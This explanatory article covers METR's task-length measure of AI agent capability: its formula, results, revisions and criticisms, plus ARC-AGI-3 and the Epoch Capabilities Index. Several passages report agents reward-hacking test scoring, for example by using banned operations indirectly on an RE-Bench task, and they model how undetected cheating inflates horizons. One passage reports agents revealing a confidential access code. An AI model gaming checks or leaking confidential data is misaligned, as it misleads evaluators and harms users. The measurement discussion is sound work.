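To test a new model, METR first chooses a scaffold, tries it on a small practice set, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on the main set several times per task, because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. METR made eight attempts per task in 2025 and now makes six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

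Scoring programs can miss reward hacking, so people also check runs flagged by language models and keyword searches. In one RE-Bench task, which is to build a text-prediction model without using certain mathematical operations, agents sometimes used the banned operations indirectly, in ways no automatic check could catch. Kwa and colleagues judged that such cheating had little effect on their results. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough budget of text to read and write, since an agent that runs out halfway will look less able than it is.

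### The curve and its formula

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 100%:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of length h. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length changes the part in brackets by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to 20.

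β determines how fast a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds by e^(−β). A model with a large β goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure within a few doublings, while one with a small β fails some easy tasks and passes some very hard ones.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives similar tasks less weight, so that a family of 16 near-identical puzzles counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The calculation does not use the model's release date, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the steady growth in METR's chart is a finding and not built into the method.

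### A worked example

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured as of late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which is enough to recover the whole curve of success rate against task length.

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, which is 3.42 doublings. So β is 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41, and each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds by about a third. (METR writes its formula with natural logarithms, which makes β about 0.58 for the same curve.)

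A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the horizon. Multiplying by β gives 0.92, and σ(0.92) is about 71%. The other rows work in the same way:

| Human time for the task | Distance from the 50% horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 3.42 doublings shorter | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.27 doublings shorter | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | none | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1.73 doublings longer | 33% |
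| 40 hours | 3.05 doublings longer | 22% |

The last row is pure extrapolation, because METR had no task longer than 30 hours.

The same goes for very high success rates. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, which on this curve requires a task 11.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about seven seconds long. It's hard to believe that a model which does half of all five-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks that short, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. METR explains that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that it is hard to time people on such tasks. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the result. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on one task in 50, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%.

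The 27-minute figure also needs caution. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter. The Decoder concluded that the model mainly excelled at longer tasks. Some of the gap probably came from a mistake that METR corrected the following March. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat and the 80% horizons generally too short.

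### How much depends on the curve

A logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so failures on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Without the easy failures, the curve could stay high for short tasks and then drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

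METR then fitted other reasonable curves to the same data. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The horizons of other models varied less. Giving all models the same slope, β, produced the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but dropped the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from two to 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024, when the best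 models' horizons crossed the two-to-30-minute range. Lee puts the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Later models all have horizons longer than 30 minutes.

### A common misreading

The five hours in a five-hour horizon are how long a human takes to do the task, not how long the agent can work alone. The agent usually finishes sooner than the human, partly because it can often write a program in one go and needs to look up less.

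The "50%" can also be misread as an even chance of success on every task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps a user with only some of the failed tasks.

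### The 2025 results

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The interval comes from a method called bootstrapping, which estimates how different the result might have been with other tasks. A computer draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks inside each family and the runs on each task, then recalculates the result. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

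Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate of the horizon more than their estimate for any single model. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if METR had chosen easy ones, every horizon would be too long by a similar factor and the growth rate would barely change.

At the time of the announcement, the best models almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take people more than about four hours. To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 runs, and o1 in two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The comparison is a little unfair to o1 because its failures were on harder tasks, but it fits the view that longer horizons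 came partly from models recovering better after mistakes.

METR also repeated the measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. The horizon grew exponentially there too, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. A likely reason is that the human times for SWE-bench assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. Leaving out that preparation shortens the times for quick tasks by a much larger factor than those for slow tasks, which makes the horizon appear to double faster.

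### Version 1.1

By the end of 2025, METR was short of tasks that the best models failed. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, with 228 tasks. It had added 73 from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

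The new tasks changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |

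Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also switched to new software for running the tests, but found this had little effect.

The revised doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks, so comparing a doubling time from early 2025 with one from 2026 requires checking which tasks each used.

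### Running out of hard tasks

Version 1.1 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, with the upper end falling from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But better models arrived within weeks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the larger task set as nearly saturated.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. If the model passes nearly everything, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Lee reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and that the confidence interval for its estimated 12-hour horizon ran from five to 66 hours.

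The bootstrap shows why the upper end of the interval moves more. Suppose, to simplify, that the set has only five very long tasks and the model fails one of them. When the computer draws five tasks at random, allowing repeats, it leaves out the failed task with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In those rounds, the model has a perfect record on long tasks, and the calculated horizon can rise to days or weeks. If the set had 30 long tasks and the model failed half of them, the computer would leave out every failure only about once in a billion rounds, so the interval would be much narrower.

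A few tasks can therefore change the central estimate a lot. Most of METR's tasks are private. When METR left out the 34 public ones, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from four public RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 succeeded much more often than Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. This could mean the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR considers the scores genuine because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem.

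Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty about the longest horizons. Tasks with the longest listed human times are more likely than others to have been overestimated. METR's rough calculation suggests that correcting for such errors would shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. As a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. This shortened recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few badly overestimated tasks do not explain the long horizons.

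On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The longest of those tasks take only about twice that long. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a curve as flat as that of Opus 4.5 in the worked example would succeed at about 41% of 30-hour tasks, while a model with a 30-hour horizon would succeed at 50%. METR has so few tasks of that length that it could hardly tell the two models apart.

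### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published the next set of tasks, called TH2, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, some of its tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set. The best public models reached a horizon of about one working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In the same update, models did much worse on tests of research judgement.

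A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, roughly half the original seven months. It falls between version 1.1's doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The results on the new tasks are therefore evidence that progress has been faster than the 2019–2025 average, but they do not show a further acceleration during 2026.

Joining the old results to the new ones doesn't give a reliable recent rate, because the answer depends too much on the starting estimate. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of 12 hours, and nine months later the best models were at about 40 hours. That is 1.7 doublings, or one about every five months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 7-hour horizon on private tasks gives 2.5 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. The second rate happens to match the TH2 trend, but the first uses METR's main estimate for the same model.

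Week-long horizons also make the next set of tasks much harder to build. To estimate a horizon accurately, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. If success fell as gradually with task length as it does for Opus 4.5, a model with a 40-hour horizon would drop to 20% success only on tasks of about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at such a task would cost more than $21,000. A steeper decline in success would lower both figures.

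## What the task-length measure leaves out

Critics have questioned almost every step of METR's method. Some objections concern only the length of the horizon, such as whether it should be 40 hours or four for the best models. Others also concern how fast the horizon grows. If all of METR's horizons were ten times too long, AI would reach each task length 3.3 doublings later, or about two years at the original rate. An error that changes from one generation of models to the next is more serious because it also distorts the growth rate.

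### Human time and difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that human time makes little sense as a scale of difficulty. They admired METR's tasks but thought the vertical axis of its chart was arbitrary. The time it takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, so it is unclear where songwriting belongs on the scale. Marcus and Davis suspected that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would score 50% on both. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then mostly reflect which tasks METR happened to pick.

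On METR's own tasks, human time predicts difficulty for AI better than this suggests. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. Nguyen and Fithian tested the link more directly with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. They treated a task's difficulty for AI as the sum of a part that depends on human time, a part shared by similar tasks, and a remainder specific to the task. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty changed little with human time.

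GPT-4's time horizon falls in that range, so Marcus and Davis were partly right about their own example. A likely reason is that the measured time includes reading. METR's researchers watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Human time may predict AI success less well on other tasks. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly track the hours they take. But OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success. One of the main researchers behind the 2025 paper wrote for METR (2026) in January that he still didn't know why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that some spatial puzzles are quick for people and hard for AI,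 while AI can do some very long human tasks quickly. It still takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. That seems right for software, but a horizon measured on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the horizon on another.

### The people who set the times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin (2026) objects to how METR timed people. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through METR employees' professional networks. The 2025 paper used 286 of their successful attempts to time 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin thinks it is unscientific to generalise from so few people, drawn from one social circle, to all software engineers.

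He also points out that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. The bonuses rewarded speed, and a rough calculation suggests that the two incentives nearly cancelled out. Someone earning $80 an hour on a task that averages four hours would gain $80 by taking an extra hour. The bonus for being fastest was the hourly rate times the average completion time, here $320. With three people on the task, an average worker had about a one-in-three chance of getting it, so giving up that chance would cost about $107.

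METR accepts in its January note that choosing different people or a different method would change the level of the horizon. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the task times by about 25%.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. Counting failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

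The doubling time is so stable because METR's tasks cover such a wide range of lengths. The longest take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a little over 13 doublings. If METR had correct times for the shortest tasks but listed the longest at twice their true length, growth across the whole range would be one doubling less than it appears, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer.

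The same error matters much more over a short period. Going from a four-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes 3.3 doublings, and if the error accounted for one of them, the true doubling time would be more than 40% longer. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that errors in the estimated times of the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias, which nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, those tasks look shorter than they should, and recent progress has been faster than the chart shows.

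### Newcomers and people who know the code

Kwa and colleagues tested how much it matters that METR's contractors were new to each project. They compared the contractors with the maintainers, who look after the code, on five real issues from one of METR's own software projects. The maintainers graded the results.

The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A maintainer fixed one error in five minutes, and a contractor needed 81. On a harder issue, a maintainer took 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 and produced work that scored 0.25 out of 1. Three AI models also tried the issues. Their results were consistent with predictions based on their time horizons and the contractors' times, but worse than predictions based on the maintainers' times.

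Applying the ratio directly would reduce a 40-hour horizon to between two and eight hours of an experienced insider's work, which is probably too large a reduction for long tasks. In these two examples, the contractor took 76 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, although one issue took the maintainer four times as long as the other. If much of the extra time is spent learning the code, it should matter less as tasks get longer. At the extreme, if newcomers always needed an extra hour and a half, a task that took them 40 hours would still take an insider more than 38. Larger tasks involve more code to learn, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between, but five issues are too few to estimate it.

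This objection also affects the trend. If insiders' advantage shrinks on longer tasks, timing insiders would make measured progress faster, as it is on SWE-bench Verified, though critics may expect it to be slower.

### Success half the time

After METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only when the required success rate was 50%. At 80% or 95%, he argued, METR's existing tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI and thinks a chart of 50% success doesn't address it.

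A statistical reason to use 50% is that the fitted curve is steepest there, so small errors in the success rate change the horizon least. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, an error of one percentage point changes the 50% horizon by about 7%, but mistaking 98% success for 99% changes the 99% horizon by a factor of more than three.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, which matches a simple calculation. An agent that is exactly 99% reliable has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), so a perfect record would be good evidence that an agent is at least that reliable.

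Whether a 50% success rate is useful to an employer depends mostly on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and the person redoes it from scratch whenever the agent fails. If checking takes one hour, the person spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8, or five hours, which saves three. If checking takes more than four hours, using the agent wastes time. METR's researcher agrees that some tasks aren't worth handing to an agent that succeeds less than 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. He adds that an agent that needs help half as often may not save half the labour, since its remaining failures will probably be more complicated.

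Everyday tasks show how much consistency matters. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test in which agents handle emails, calendars and receipts, some out of date or fraudulent. Each agent tried every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded all three times on fewer than half the tasks. About 10% of attempts that got the right result still broke a safety requirement, for example by revealing a confidential access code.

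The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also evidence of how agents fail. If an agent had a fixed chance of going wrong in each minute of human work, its success rate would have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. Its success rate on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is that horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of h. The 80% horizons in METR's 2025 paper were only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. Success therefore fell more gradually with length than a single failure rate implies, probably because some short tasks contain something the agent can't do and some long ones don't.

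Marcus's objection mostly concerns how long the horizons are rather than how fast they grow. In the 2025 results, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR has no data to show whether the 99% horizon is growing at the same rate.

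### Clean tasks and messy work

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from real work:

- A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended it can be and how much it depends on sensible value judgements.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require the agent to make good use of a scarce resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess.
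- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the agent changes them.

They turned these differences and others, such as novelty, into 16 factors and used them to give each task a messiness score. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 paper passed more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks this should have been METR's main result. The 30% figure isn't adjusted for length, so models may have done worse on that half partly because its tasks were longer.

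METR's main defence is that models improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of its tasks, with no sign of a plateau on either. If that holds generally, messiness shortens the time horizon but doesn't change how fast it grows. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison can't show how fast AI is improving at work that no program can score.

Progress on messy work will probably be slower, because developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can score. METR concluded in its January note that a benchmark would avoid overstating real-world ability only if its tasks were more realistic than the AI companies' own training exercises, which is hard for a small nonprofit to achieve. As companies train models on more of these exercises, the gap between the models' performance on clean and messy work could widen.

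### When people judge the work

METR has also asked people to grade code that had passed automatic tests. In its *Research Update* (2025), agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Reviewers judged whether a project could accept each change without substantial extra work, checking for missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation, untidy formatting and low general quality. The agents often wrote working code that the project could not use without changes. METR took this as a sign that automatic scoring may overestimate agents, although 18 tasks are too few for reliable percentages.

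In a larger study that followed in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark's score. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or broke other parts of the program, and some did not do their main job.

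Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review changes written by people and used the results to correct for noise. After this correction, the agents scored about half as high with the maintainers as on the benchmark. They may also have been improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's, but the evidence for that was weaker.

A stricter standard can shorten an agent's horizon far more than it lowers its score. Suppose reviewers accept two-thirds of the work that passes automatic tests, however long the task. An agent then has to pass the tests on 75% of tasks to reach 50% by the reviewers' standard. If its success rate fell as gradually with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's does, its horizon would be about six and a half times shorter. If reviewers accepted only half, the agent would need a perfect automatic score to reach 50%, and its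 horizon would shrink to almost nothing.

These are rough illustrations, since reviewers probably accept solutions to short tasks more often and METR's tasks are not the ones in SWE-bench. Rejected changes can also often be fixed. Human programmers routinely revise their code after a reviewer's comments, and an agent could do the same.

*Benchmarking Real Work* suggests making human grading easier by collecting tasks from engineers as they do their jobs. Before starting a task, the engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough description of the goal. Afterwards, an AI turns these into precise instructions and a list of conditions for an automated judge. Because the engineer has just done the work, they should find it much easier than a stranger would to check the judge or grade an agent's attempt.

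### Work other than software

METR later measured horizons in other fields. Those for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes partly to the models' poor vision. The January note puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

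The follow-up also found similar exponential trends in the other domains. If these continue at seven months per doubling, a domain whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than software's is three to four years behind. That is a long time for anyone planning around office work, but much less than one might expect from a hundredfold gap. The delay could grow if companies concentrate their training on programming.

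The mix of subjects can affect even a horizon for software tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. That range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests could raise the model's horizon sharply without making the model much better at other work.

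The objection about domains therefore applies to any claim that AI can do 40 hours of work in general, but not to the figure for METR's own tasks. It also doesn't show that progress in other fields is slower.

### Cheating and leaked answers

An agent that cheats gets credit for a task it may be unable to do. Several people at METR review each suspicious run and can change its score, but cheating that neither METR's checks nor its staff notice can still affect the result.

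The more common undetected cheating is, the more it would inflate the measured horizon. Going by the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, if the agent got away with cheating on 5% of the runs it would otherwise fail, its 50% horizon would appear to be about 1.2 times its true length. At 20%, it would appear to be about 2.4 times its true length. A constant rate of cheating would inflate the horizons without changing their trend, but a rise from 5% to 20% between one generation of models and the next would add about one false doubling to the trend.

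Leaked answers have a similar effect. Witkin notes that about a third of the full HCAST collection has solutions on the public internet, so models may have seen them during training. He could match 35 of the 46 task families in METR's 2025 test to HCAST's own ratings of this risk. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

When METR excluded its public tasks, most models' horizons barely changed, which partly answers this objection. However, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell sharply.

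### Asking models for judgement

METR's November 2026 update tests some of what the critics say is missing. Kinniment and colleagues included both longer tasks and open-ended ones that resemble parts of AI research. In one open-ended task, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

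Both tasks require judging quality that no program can check. A researcher who designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how the result could mislead. The score therefore depends on what METR's staff consider useful. They know the work well, but other researchers might have different preferences.

The finding that none of the designs was useful is hard to reconcile with another result in the same summary. Newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were, in METR's words, "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These results could both be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use, but the summary doesn't define the bar. On this evidence, the newest models are close to an acceptable standard but have not produced a useful design.

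A move from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year is real progress. But two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

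It is unclear whether AI judgement is improving at the same rate as programming ability but lagging behind it, or improving more slowly. The similar trends on messier tasks and in other domains are evidence for a lag, but they come largely from tasks with clear answers. The maintainers' reviews provide some evidence of slower progress, and Naam argues from company records that progress is also slower in real research work.

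## Tests of learning on new problems and combined capability scores

To measure a time horizon, METR has to time people on its tasks, and developers can train their models on similar tasks. Other researchers have looked for measures that avoid one or both problems. They have tested how quickly an AI learns an unfamiliar game, combined the results of many benchmarks into one score, and proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how it performs on tasks.

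### Learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued since 2019 that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill by programming it in or by training a system on enough examples. A chess program may beat every grandmaster after playing millions of games against itself, far more than any person plays, but this practice doesn't help it play cards. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent.

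Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a test should use problems that are new to the system rather than a long list of office tasks, which a developer can prepare it for.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that require only basic knowledge people have without schooling, such as how objects behave. Players get no instructions about the rules or what counts as winning. Playing a game has four components, which can be seen in a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first is trying things and watching what happens, which ARC Prize calls exploration. The second is forming a mental model of the game that is good enough to predict where a patrol will go next. The third is goal-setting,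 which is needed because the games give only rare signs of success. The fourth is planning and execution, which here means finding a route and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. People can solve all the games. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, and an AI that needs more actions has learned less efficiently. Leaving out players who didn't finish probably makes the standard somewhat stricter than average human play.

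### GPT-6 Astra and its memory

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six settings of reasoning effort and with two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

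| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the memory features, Astra did better at its lowest effort setting than it did at maximum effort without them. So its main difficulty under the standard scaffold was probably losing track of what it had worked out, and extra reasoning only partly made up for that. (The drop from 35.2% to 17.5% when Astra reasons a little is odd and suggests that the scores in that column are noisy.) On games Astra solved with both scaffolds, the memory features also halved the amount of text it processed.

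ARC Prize now publishes scores both with the standard scaffold and with memory features. It argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold, which also gives the fairest comparison between companies. The scores with memory features are more useful for judging what an agent can do in use, since customers get those features too.

With those features and maximum effort, Astra beat the human standard on nearly every level and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for one move in a plan. In a separate trial, it could also write and run code. For the maze game, it wrote a program for navigation,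 then added others for combat, for the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what had happened. ARC Prize does not compare that trial with human play, because the human players had no such tools.

The 51.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that Astra learns more efficiently than people. It is based only on actions taken inside a game. Chollet's definition would also require correcting for prior training, and Astra has had far more of that than any person. People also had little reason to use fewer actions. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each completed game, and pressing a button to see what it does is often quicker than thinking about it. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts, including bonuses.

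Astra has nearly saturated ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, but scores on any new test will not be comparable with the earlier ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with this break between benchmarks by estimating a single number for each model from its results on many of them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

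score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in METR's formula. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, but only within a narrow range of capability.

Epoch starts with nothing but the scores and has to work backwards to the other numbers. Suppose two models take two benchmarks:

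| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 5% |
| Model B | 95% | 73% |

The logarithm of a score's odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), reverses the S-curve and gives α × (C − D). For model A, these values are about 1 on X and −3 on Y. For model B, they are 3 on X and 1 on Y.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Setting X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 gives model A a capability of 1 and model B a capability of 3. Moving from A to B raises capability by 2 and the value on Y by 4, so Y has a slope of 2. Model B's value of 1 on Y must equal 2 × (3 − D), so Y's difficulty, D, is 2.5. Here four scores determine four unknowns exactly. Epoch has many more scores, which never fit the formula perfectly, so it looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit best.

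Suppose a newer model, C, skips benchmark X and scores 95% on Y. Its value there is 3, so its capability is 2.5 + 3/2, or 4. The formula predicts that it would score about 98% on X. The step from B to C would look large on Y and tiny on X, which is close to saturation, but the index counts it as one unit either way.

The index can outlast any single benchmark. When an old test no longer separates the best models, a harder one replaces it, and models scored on both link the two. The public notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that a model doesn't have to take every test. Because models and benchmarks share one scale, the index also shows which tests have become too easy for a given model.

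### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150 and measures other models from there.

| Model | Released | ECI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |

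A one-point gap means little, because the ranges for the last two models overlap almost completely, and o3-pro has 147.5 in this table but 148.8 in another from Epoch AI.

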